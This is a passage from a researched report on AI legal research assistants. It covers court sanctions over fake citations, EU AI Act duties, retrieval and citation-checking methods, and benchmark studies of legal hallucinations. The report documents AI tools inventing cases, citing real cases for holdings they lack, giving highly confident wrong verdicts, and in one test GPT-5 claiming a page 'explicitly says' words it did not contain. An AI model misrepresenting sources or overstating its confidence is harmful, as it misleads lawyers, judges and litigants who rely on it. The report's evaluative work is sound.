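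The city's lawyer also argued that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were fake. The judge considered this irrelevant and quoted an earlier Alabama decision, which called it a "stroke of pure luck" if real authorities happened to support the same point. In Toulmin's terms, the claim may have been right, but its backing was false. A court filing has to justify its conclusion, so being right does not excuse citing invented cases.

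Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 case in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The brief cited real decisions, but the defendants complained that it contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the lawyer who had signed it admitted using AI to revise it without verifying its citations, and filed a correction. The correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place.

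That edit shows how little a check of quotations can establish. Software that searches a decision for the quoted words would have flagged the first version. It would have found nothing wrong with the second, which contained no quotations but would still have misled readers about what the courts had held.

The Delaware lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. He gave the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm because of its safeguards. In both cases, the policy affected who took the blame but did not keep false law out of the brief. These failures suggest that a policy should require someone to open each cited decision and record what it held, which is harder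 to skip than a general instruction to verify. Two failures do not show that policies are useless, since nobody hears about the briefs that a policy saved.

Courts do punish lawyers they catch misdescribing the law. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance case over "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

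### What the EU asks of the tool

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and reserves most of its duties for those it classes as high-risk. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Classification depends on the intended purpose, so a research assistant is on the list if it is sold to judges but not if it is sold only to law firms.

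The Act makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. Its preamble gives indexing and searching files as examples. A company could therefore argue that a tool that only retrieves decisions is exempt, though the company must document its reasons. That argument would be much weaker for a tool that tells a judge "The landlord probably may not end the lease." A tool that selects the passages it ranks as most relevant falls somewhere in between, but it could influence the judge as much as one that states a conclusion.

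Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that makes the system, to design it so that users can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and the circumstances in which it may fail, and describe any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and disregard that output when they see fit. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A court that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

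Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly and adversely affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A tenant facing eviction could learn that the judge had used an assistant to find precedents and had relied on *Alder v. Finch*. She would have to ask the court, because the duty falls on the system's user, not its maker. The article does not clearly entitle her to the list of decisions the assistant retrieved, which she would need to discover that it had missed a relevant one.

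The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems listed in Annex III. A court or company planning around either date should check the current consolidated text.

### The missing rule on evidence

None of these rules explicitly requires an assistant to show the passage behind each statement. Article 13 comes closest, because a judge can hardly interpret a legal conclusion without knowing its source. But a provider might argue that a good manual and a published accuracy figure are enough, and the article's wording leaves this unclear.

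Putting the duty on people makes sense because the rule then applies to any tool, including future ones, and because a court can fine a lawyer more easily than it can inspect software. The rule also gives lawyers a reason to buy assistants that show their sources. If English lawyers must check answers against the National Archives, an assistant that links each statement to the right paragraph there saves them time on every answer.

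That pressure on toolmakers is weakest when their users represent themselves in court. New York's model rule applies to these users as well as to lawyers, but a tenant with a free chatbot and no subscription to a legal database has fewer means of complying. Even in a law firm, the person who chooses the software may not be the one who checks its citations, and a duty to verify does not by itself make verification easier.

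A rule for tools could require a link to the official text of each authority, the passage relied on, and any later decision that limits the authority. It could also require a list of the courts and dates searched, to help readers spot omissions. Companies might comply in form only, with assistants attaching a genuine passage to every sentence whether or not it supports the sentence. The corrected Delaware brief similarly cited real cases for holdings they did not contain. A regulator would have to test whether the evidence supported the statements, and Williams found almost no measurements of this kind that a court could use.

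## How does a legal research assistant find its evidence?

To answer the lease question, an assistant must find section 12, *Alder v. Finch* and *Birch v. Lowe* in a database that may hold millions of documents. Legal assistants usually do this with retrieval-augmented generation. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare the method to answering a question with the book open, because the language model is given the relevant texts and need not rely on memory. They add that every step, from splitting the documents to writing the answer, can introduce errors.

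### Cutting documents into passages

Software first cuts every document into passages, because a question about late rent may concern only one paragraph of a long decision. The simplest way is to cut by length. *L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) describes a legal question-answering system that divides a user's own files into 500-character windows, with a new window starting every 100 characters. Because the windows overlap, any sentence of up to 400 characters appears whole in at least one of them.

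Overlap does not help if a sentence depends on text much further away. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* gives the example of an item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution that consists only of a phrase about "religious entities and temples of any cult". The words that forbid governments to tax them come earlier in the article, so nobody could tell from the item alone that it concerns tax.

Splitting a document along its own structure reduces this problem. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system for questions about AI legislation that keeps each clause with its heading. When a list continues into a new passage, the system repeats the list's introductory words. It split 3,653 documents into 812,537 passages and stored the version, page and character position of each, so that a citation can open the exact place. A definition or exception elsewhere in the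 statute still ends up in a different passage, which the search has to find separately.

### Searching by words

The software then builds an index that lists the passages in which each word occurs. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still in wide use, ranks those passages. For each word in the query, one common version calculates

IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × B)

and the passage's score is the sum over all the query words. The symbols mean the following:

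- f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage.
- IDF (inverse document frequency) measures how rare the word is. It equals ln((N + 1) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.
- B adjusts for length. It equals 1 − b + b × (length of the passage / average length), so long passages need more matches to score as well as short ones.
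- k and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. A higher k gives more credit for repeating a word, and a higher b penalises length more.

Suppose a lawyer searches 10,000 passages, averaging 12 words each, for "frequent late payments". If 100 passages contain "frequent", 500 contain "late" and 1,000 contain "payments", the IDFs are 4.6, 3.0 and 2.3. Two invented passages score as follows.

| Passage | Words | B | "frequent" | "late" | "payments" | Score |
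|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two late payments in three months do not amount to frequent lateness. | 12 | 1 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Late payments of council tax carry interest, and the council may add a fee if late payments continue. | 18 | 1.375 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6.4 |

The tax passage contains "late" and "payments" twice each, but the repetition raises their contribution to its score by only about a fifth, partly because the passage is longer. The holding in *Birch v. Lowe* ranks higher because it also contains the rarest word.

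Suppose the holding in *Marsh v. Reed*, the decision on ignored warnings, reads: "Missing the rent day twice in five months after a written warning is enough for section 12." This sentence contains none of the three query words, so it scores zero, although it matters more to this tenant than either passage in the table.

### Searching by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A neural network produces it, having learned from many examples to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Gaikwad and colleagues use lists of 1,536 numbers. To compare a question with a passage, their system calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

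cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the first number in a times the first in b, plus the second times the second, and so on. |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with (4, 3) for the lawyer's question, (3, 4) for the passage from *Marsh v. Reed* and (4, −3) for the tax passage. Each list, treated as a vector, has a length of 5. The similarity between the question and *Marsh v. Reed* is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, while for the tax passage it is (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28. This search would find the decision that BM25 missed.

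The two searches make different mistakes, so systems often combine them. Gaikwad and colleagues compared the methods on 356 questions about bills and policies, measuring recall, the average share of the needed passages that appeared in the top 15. BM25 reached 72.9%, embeddings 78.5% and the combination 80.5%. They merged the ranked lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which scores a passage by adding 1 / (60 + its rank) for each list it appears on, so a passage found by both searches tends to rank higher. If *Marsh v. Reed* came first in the search by meaning but did not appear in the word search, it would score 1/61, or 0.016. A passage that came fifteenth in both lists would score 2/75, or 0.027, and rank above it.

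### Similar text, different law

Neither search takes account of who made a statement. Suppose the decision in *Birch v. Lowe* records an argument by the landlord's lawyer that the court rejected: "Two late payments in three months amount to frequent lateness." The embedding of this sentence would probably be very close to that of the holding, which differs by two words. BM25 scores the rejected argument higher than the holding, 10.6 to 9.9, because it is shorter. Magesh and colleagues found a real error of this kind when they tested Westlaw's AI research assistant in May 2024. The assistant answered that a federal appeals court had recognised a statute as unconstitutional, but the court had rejected the defendant's claim that it was.

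Other passages state a court's own view and still do not settle the question, because the court was too junior or belonged to another jurisdiction. Systems usually deal with rank in a second stage called reranking, in which slower software reorders the best results of the first search. Pang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-R1*, give a formula for Chinese criminal cases:

base score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × authority

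Relevance comes from the search, authority depends on the level of the court, and α is the weight given to relevance over authority. With an invented α of 0.7, a trial court's decision with a relevance of 0.9 and an authority of 0.2 scores 0.69. An appeal court's decision with 0.8 for both scores 0.80 and ranks higher. To show a range of outcomes, the system then subtracts from the score of any case whose sentence resembles that of a case it has already picked. A version for leases might return *Alder v. Finch* and *Birch v. Lowe* together, which would help a lawyer who has to anticipate the other side.

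A weighted sum is a poor way to represent jurisdiction, though. A foreign supreme court's decision on late rent could outscore *Birch v. Lowe*, even though the trial court has to follow *Birch v. Lowe*. It seems better to list binding and persuasive decisions separately. Removing foreign decisions altogether would lose some useful arguments.

Similarity search handles dates poorly because successive versions of a law are nearly identical. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* gives the example of asking whether Brazil's constitution protected a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment only added housing to the list of social rights in Article 6 in 2000. The old and new versions share most of their words, so their embeddings are close together, and a search without a date filter has no principled way to choose between them. One date per provision may not be enough, because a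 law can take effect months after its publication or apply to earlier events.

A rule can also change while its text stays the same. The wording of Brazil's presumption of innocence dates from 1988. In 1991 the courts allowed imprisonment after a failed first appeal, in 2009 they required a final judgment first, in 2016 they returned to the 1991 position, and in 2019 they again required a final judgment. Someone researching the law as it stood in 2017 needs the 2016 decision as well as the text.

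Checking the later treatment of the cited decision does not always solve this. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's assistant, relied on a description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in another case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, but no court had overturned *Reynolds*. A lawyer who looked up only *Reynolds* in a citator might have found nothing wrong, so the check has to include the decision where the rule originated.

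### Tracing the official acts behind a rule

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* argues that better similarity scores cannot solve these problems because similarity and legal validity are different. It sets three conditions for legally adequate retrieval. A reader must be able to recover the surrounding provisions a passage depends on, the passage must have been valid on the date in question, and the system must be able to trace the official acts that gave the rule its force.

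Suppose a later Act added the serious-harm condition to section 12. The chain for the lease would then run from the Act that created the section, through the amendment, to *Alder v. Finch*, *Birch v. Lowe* and *Marsh v. Reed*. Each entry would record the date, the authority responsible, the legal effect and a source where a lawyer can check it. If an entry is missing, the system should report the gap. If no version of the section was in force on the relevant date, the system should not substitute the nearest one.

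The paper proposes storing every such act as its own database entry and giving the language model a small set of fixed operations, such as "fetch the version in force on this date". The model would turn the user's question into these operations and put the results into prose, but it would not decide which version was in force. Searches would then be repeatable, and reviewers could audit them.

The proposal is convincing for statutes, where an amendment has a date and an official text, but the paper reports no experiment comparing the proposal with ordinary retrieval. Legal experts would also have to build and maintain the database. Case law is harder because courts often change a rule without announcing it. *Marsh v. Reed* does not overrule *Birch v. Lowe*, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about how far it narrows the earlier decision. The paper says software should flag such a point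 for a lawyer rather than settle it silently.

Citator editors already make judgments like these, but a language model with access to those judgments can still make mistakes. Westlaw's assistant could draw on markers from KeyCite, Westlaw's citator, yet one of its answers in the 2024 test described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing a U.S. Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

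### Three ways to attach evidence

A legal research assistant can search for passages and cite them as it writes, write first and look for support afterwards, or extract quotations first and write only from those. A survey, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), found that 58% of the methods that draw on outside sources retrieve material before writing, while 18% retrieve it afterwards.

An assistant that cites as it writes usually receives labeled passages and adds a label after each statement. The program can reject any label that does not belong to a fetched passage, which rules out invented cases as sources. The program can also prevent misquotation. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that allows only words that continue a passage in the source whenever the model begins a quotation.

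On one set of general questions, a small model scored 13 out of 100 for quoting the right passages when it was simply instructed to quote, and 55 when a program forced it to copy accurately. But with another small model and biomedical questions, the program lowered the score from 29 to 21. Forcing a model to copy accurately doesn't ensure that it copies the relevant sentence. The models were also generally better at finding the right document than the right passage within it.

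Looking for sources after writing leaves fewer statements unsourced than citing while writing, and the assistant can delete a statement if it finds no support for it. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches, mostly with an older and fairly small model. On a fact-checking test, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the sources it should have cited. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and covered 74% of the sources. On another test, citing afterwards did better on both measures. The researchers recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing only for tasks where precision matters most.

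That recommendation is doubtful for legal argument. Suppose the model writes from memory that two late payments are not frequent lateness, and then searches for support. It will find *Birch v. Lowe*, which supports that claim, but may miss *Marsh v. Reed*, which contradicts it. A judge who accepts a conclusion and then looks for reasons has the same problem.

If the assistant extracts quotations before writing its answer, the evidence can still affect the conclusion. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a question-answering system for researchers, prompts its model to copy passages that explicitly address the question, never to paraphrase, and to return an empty list for a document that contains none. An assistant could then write its answer from those quotations alone. But the extraction might drop something important. The judge's remark about written warnings in *Birch v. Lowe* does not explicitly address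 how many late payments count as frequent, so the model might leave it out, and the answer would lose its most useful caveat.

| Method | Errors it can prevent | Errors that remain likely |
|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | Invented sources and, if the program restricts the wording, misquotations | A real passage attached to a statement it does not support |
| Searching for support afterwards | Statements without any source | Support for a conclusion that contrary evidence should have changed |
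| Extracting quotations first | Statements from memory with no basis in the sources | Missing context, and misreadings of the quotations |

The best starting point for legal research seems to be extracting quotations first, as long as the assistant also searches for decisions that support the opposite conclusion.

### Checking the quotations

A program can check whether a quotation appears in its source by searching for its exact characters. An exact match is strong evidence that the assistant copied the words correctly. But a genuine quotation can fail the test because of a different dash or capital letter, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, also accept small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle.

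Ellipses are risky in legal quotations. The quotation "Two late payments in three months do … amount to frequent lateness" uses only words from *Birch v. Lowe*, in their original order, but reverses the holding. A checker that accepts ellipses should at least show the reader the omitted words.

The program must also search the right text for each quotation. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a check of 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, 90% of which matched. Nearly half of the failures seem to have occurred because the model had quoted a different part of the database. The paper notes that a match does not prove that the quotation supports the value recorded beside it.

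Zhang and colleagues measured how often genuine quotations support the claims they accompany. They gave 14 language models 222 questions about medical guidelines and asked for a word-for-word quotation after every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but another model, acting as judge, found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the rest had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guidelines for better quotations, the fully supported share rose to 85.1%, so the main fault was quoting too little. In the lease example, the same fault would be claiming that section 12 requires both frequent lateness and serious harm, but quoting only the words about lateness.

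Checking whether evidence supports a claim requires reading the two together, and many systems use a second language model to do this. In the system built by Gaikwad and colleagues, this model compares each statement with its cited passages. If support is missing, it can trigger another search, and the system drops statements that remain unsupported. Without this step, recall fell from 83.0% to 76.5%, because the extra searches had found passages that earlier ones missed. The checker can also be wrong, and its approval does not show that a statement is legally correct.

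*LegalGraphRAG* (2026) applies a stricter test before the assistant writes anything. It checks each condition of a retrieved provision against the facts of the case and removes provisions that do not apply, along with the precedents that depend on them. This makes sense for choosing among criminal charges, where most provisions are irrelevant. It would be a mistake for the lease question, because the landlord loses precisely because the tenant does not meet a condition of section 12. Removing section 12 and *Birch v. Lowe* would delete the reasons for the answer.

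### Searching again

A single search rarely finds everything, because some questions become clear only after the researcher reads the first results. A researcher who learns from *Birch v. Lowe* that written warnings may matter would then search for cases about them. Newer systems give the searching to an agent, a language model that chooses each next step and decides when to stop.

In Yuan and Wang's system, a language model uses a checklist to judge whether the evidence supports an answer, comes from the right jurisdiction, fits the relevant dates and is free of contradictions. If something is missing, it writes notes for the next search. Yuan and Wang compared this repeated searching with a single search on 100 American bar exam questions. The citation score rose from 0.13 to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many citations support their claims with how many claims have such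 support. The share of claims without any citation fell from 34% to 13%. In a separate test on 594 bar exam questions, searching hardly changed the number of correct answers. On 50 questions about recent law, a single search did about as well as repeated searches, at 0.75 against 0.72.

Pang and colleagues trained a model to choose at each turn whether to search statutes, search precedents or stop. The training rewarded correct answers and useful evidence, and penalised repetitive searching. On two sets of Chinese legal tasks, the model averaged 60 points, against 38 for ordinary retrieval with models of the same size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far larger model, scored 66 without any retrieval, so a good score on such tests does not show that an assistant can produce evidence for its answers.

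Gaikwad and colleagues allow up to four rounds of searching, and their full system reached 83.0% recall. A single search combining BM25 and embeddings reached 80.5%, with about two model calls per question instead of nearly nine. This difference of 2.5 percentage points is a fairer estimate of the gain from repeated searching than the drop to 73.7% when the later rounds are turned off, because the full system's first round spreads its results across documents and relies on later rounds to fill the gaps. The extra calls may still be worthwhile in law, where one missing decision can change the answer.

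*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* points out that an agent may also skip a necessary step, such as checking whether a later decision changed the rule, even if it uses every tool correctly. *LawCompass* (2026), a legal research system with separate agents for planning, searching and writing, has a partial safeguard. If its planner fails to produce a usable plan, the system falls back on three standard tasks: collecting the legal authorities, finding cases and analysing practical risks.

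It is hardest to judge whether the evidence is sufficient when the missing decision contradicts a coherent answer. An agent that has found section 12, *Alder v. Finch* and *Birch v. Lowe* could meet every item on Yuan and Wang's checklist. It would have support from the right jurisdiction and no contradiction, so it would stop without having seen *Marsh v. Reed*. A fixed rule could help by requiring the agent, before it stops, to retrieve every later decision that cites section 12 or *Birch v. Lowe*. That search would find *Marsh v. Reed* whatever wording the court used, as long as the decision cites the section and is in the database.

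## How often does the cited evidence fail to support the answer?

An assistant can find the right decisions and still cite them for things they do not say. Researchers measure how often this happens with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose an assistant that missed *Marsh v. Reed*, the decision on ignored warnings, gave this answer to the lease question:

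| Statement | Citations | Do the citations support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 12 requires both frequent lateness and serious harm. | Section 12 | Yes |
| Seven late payments in twelve months were frequent lateness, but two in three months were not. | *Alder v. Finch*, *Birch v. Lowe* | Yes, each supports half |
| A tenant who pays late twice after a written warning is frequently late. | *Birch v. Lowe* | No, the judge only remarked that such a tenant might fare worse |
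| The landlord probably may not end this lease. | None | No |

The citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support at least part of their statement, so precision is 75%. Both figures depend on rules that researchers choose. Researchers who require no citation for a conclusion drawn from earlier statements would leave out the last row, which would raise recall to 67%. Deleting the citation for the statement about written warnings would raise precision to 100% without improving the answer.

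That statement is good law, because *Marsh v. Reed* held much the same thing. But a lawyer who copied it into a brief would misdescribe *Birch v. Lowe*. A test of legal AI therefore has to grade separately whether the statement of law is correct and whether the cited case supports it.

### The Stanford study of 2024

In 2024 LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested such claims with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before trying them on the tools (with one exception), so they could not pick the ones that produced errors.

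Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, some of them from practice bar exams. Seventy concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, such as whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

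The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product. For comparison they also asked GPT-4, which had to answer without searching. They graded every response by hand, first for correctness. Any factual error made a response incorrect, while a partial answer with no errors counted as correct. They then graded the correct responses for groundedness, by checking whether the key statements cited legal sources that supported them and applied to the question. A decision from the wrong jurisdiction did not count. The two grades produced three outcomes:

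- An accurate response was correct and grounded.
- A hallucinated response was incorrect, or it was correct but cited a source that did not support it or did not apply.
- An incomplete response was a refusal, or a correct answer that cited nothing for its key statements.

A fourth grader, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 responses and reached the same outcome for 85.4% of them.

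| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Overall, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI, but only because it gave so few full answers, as the last column (calculated from the others) shows.

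Westlaw's longer answers probably explain some, but not all, of the gap between its hallucination rate and that of Lexis+ AI. A single error made the whole response count as a hallucination, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written answers 1.6 times as long, with errors just as frequent per word, its rate would have risen from 17% to about 26%, still below Westlaw's.

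These figures are out of date, since they describe products from the spring of 2024. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult questions, and they state that their rates are not estimates for ordinary use. The study did show that searching a legal database had not eliminated hallucinations, although the vendors' marketing suggested it had.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, included Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's assistant. LawSites, a legal technology news site, reported complaints that the comparison with Lexis+ AI was unfair. Lexis+ AI searches court decisions and statutes, whereas Practical Law is a collection of how-to guides, templates and checklists. Thomson Reuters said that researching primary law was "not its intended use". Ask Practical Law AI had failed a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented from a same-sex marriage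 ruling that she had in fact joined. When a law firm's knowledge officer put the same question to Westlaw's assistant, it corrected the false premise.

The comparison was unfair, but Thomson Reuters bore much of the responsibility because it had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's assistant. The company granted access after the first version appeared, and the researchers ran their questions on the assistant in late May. The assistant was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed a lower hallucination rate, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

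LexisNexis also said that its own analysis showed far fewer hallucinations, and that it had upgraded Lexis+ AI in late April, after most of the testing. The researchers agree that their results do not cover the upgraded version. LexisNexis's other objection, that they defined hallucination too broadly, is less convincing. The company promised that its linked citations led to real documents, but Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep that promise by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision on school segregation, whether or not the case was relevant.

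The wide definition makes the results easy to misquote. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper on measuring legal hallucinations, cites the study for "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses". This is wrong, because the study's rates cover every kind of false statement and misused source. A reader who checked only that the study exists would not notice the mistake.

### Why a misused case is harder to spot than an invented one

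A reader can catch an invented case by searching a database, but a misused case is real and will appear in the search. To catch the misuse, the reader has to open the decision, find the relevant passage, work out whether the court or one of the parties is speaking, and compare the passage with the claim.

Lexis+ AI made an error of this kind when it described a Missouri statute that criminalised unauthorised camping on state land. It cited *Byrd v. State*, a real decision that discusses the statute at length, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck the statute down in that decision. A lawyer who searched the decision for the statute's number would find it and might check no further.

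Court filings also contain misused cases. A public tracker of AI hallucinations lists 2,203 court matters, and *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

Software, like people, has difficulty checking whether a citation supports a claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took about 2,750 citations from court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted some of them. The easy version replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and the hard version changed only the page number. Verma then gave 14 language model configurations the passage and the text of the cited page, and asked whether the page supported the claim. The models caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% of those in briefs.

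In one case, a claim about the rule that courts must read statements in context had a corrupted citation, which pointed to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and said that the page "explicitly says" something about context, attributing words to the page that were not there. It gave similar explanations for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it failed to catch. A lawyer who relied on the explanation instead of opening the page would become more confident in a bad citation.

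Stricter instructions helped the models catch more wrong pages but also made them reject more good ones. False alarms were frequent even without those instructions. Suppose a court opinion contains 50 citations, five of them to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would flag about three of the five wrong citations and six of the 45 good ones, so two in three warnings would be false. *Who Checks the Citations?* found a similar problem with errors planted in briefs. GPT-5 detected 84.4% of them, but its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was only 55%. That implies about six in ten warnings were false.

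A wrong page number is an artificial error, and often harmless, because the case may support the claim a few pages earlier. Verma's test is better evidence of whether a model reads the page than of how often it would miss a seriously misstated holding. Newer models may also do better. But a checker that accepts a page because it concerns the same dispute would probably have accepted *Byrd v. State* too.

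### What newer tests have measured

The largest public comparison of legal research products since the Stanford study is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, collected 200 questions and reference answers from law firms. In July 2025 it put the questions to three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers who could use any research tool without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had produced them.

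Accuracy counted for 50% of the total score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and whether the response was ready to share with a colleague or client for 10%. The AI products scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, the same as the average for the specialised products, but their average score for sources was six points higher than ChatGPT's.

The tools may well have improved since Lexis+ AI achieved 65% accuracy in 2024, but comparing that figure with the 80% in the Vals AI study can't establish this, because the two studies scored errors differently. Graders at Vals AI awarded up to three points for accuracy, and a response with minor errors could still earn two. A score of 80% could therefore mean that 80 responses in 100 were perfect and 20 were worthless, or that 40 were perfect and 60 had minor errors. The Stanford study counted any response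 with a factual error as a hallucination. By that standard, the first set would contain up to 20 hallucinations and the second might contain 60.

The comparison with lawyers also needs care. Their answers were shorter and lost points for leaving out parts of the model answer. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that they had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to ask for more. Every question also named the jurisdiction to search, so the AI products didn't have to choose one, which they often do incorrectly. Scores fell by 14 points on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction.

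The bigger gap is that all the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer reports that at least one large vendor took the test and then withheld its results. A company is more likely to withdraw after a bad score than a good one, so the published scores probably make the field look better than it is. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

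Evidence about the leading products is mostly anecdotal. LLRX points out that the Stanford study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the Westlaw version of Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, released that August. It also describes *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court criticised a brief prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. This case shows that the error still happens with a current product, but a single case can't establish how often.

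Demir's own experiment tested newer models, though not legal products. Each item was an excerpt from a court opinion that cited a case, with the description of the case's holding blanked out. The model had to choose the right holding from five candidates or answer "none". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none". Six language models still chose a holding in 38–86% of those items.

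He also tested decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one chose a wrong holding in 30% of those items, but it also answered "none" for 26% of the items that did contain the right holding. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations. The language models were mostly small and inexpensive, ran on low reasoning settings, and never saw the cited decision itself. A legal research product that retrieves the decision should do better. But the experiment does reproduce a search that has missed the right case, and many models then picked a holding that looked close.

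None of these tests provides a current figure comparable to the Stanford rates. Williams concludes that the existing studies cover different tasks and use methods too different for their results to be compared. One study he reviews found that law professors generally preferred AI answers on contract law to answers by other professors. That finding is useful for teaching, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because readers can prefer a wrong answer.

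### Does the assistant's confidence help?

Lawyers would know where to look for errors if assistants sounded less sure when they were wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested whether three consumer chatbots do this, using 60 disputes under Indian contract law. The researchers adapted the disputes from decided cases and removed the names. In the tests, run early in 2026, each chatbot had to give a verdict, the statute behind it and its confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers counted high-confidence errors, meaning wrong verdicts with a confidence of at least 9.

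| Chatbot | Wrong verdicts | High-confidence errors | High-confidence errors as a share of all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

Meta AI was highly confident every time it was wrong, so its confidence gave no warning of errors. The instructions told each chatbot to answer as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and to give a definitive verdict, which the researchers concede may have raised the confidence scores.

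The study attributes many of the errors to the chatbots' training, in which older court decisions outweigh newer statutes. Ten of the disputes concerned a 2018 amendment that made it easier to force someone to carry out a contract. In one, a buyer hired somebody else to complete a deal and sued the seller for the cost without giving notice. The amended statute requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity invented a seven-day period. ChatGPT got seven of these ten disputes right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. These scores only weakly support the study's explanation, because each chatbot got just one more right on the ten disputes about damages and contract terms. The peak rate of 31.7% covers all 60 disputes, not just those about the amendment.

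John and colleagues then surveyed a convenience sample of 380 Indian law students about how they check AI answers. Of these, 52.6% said they cross-checked only "sometimes". Students who had come across fake citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The researchers suggest that a bad experience teaches students to check. It is at least as plausible that students who check more find more fake citations.

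### Severity, missed authorities and detectability

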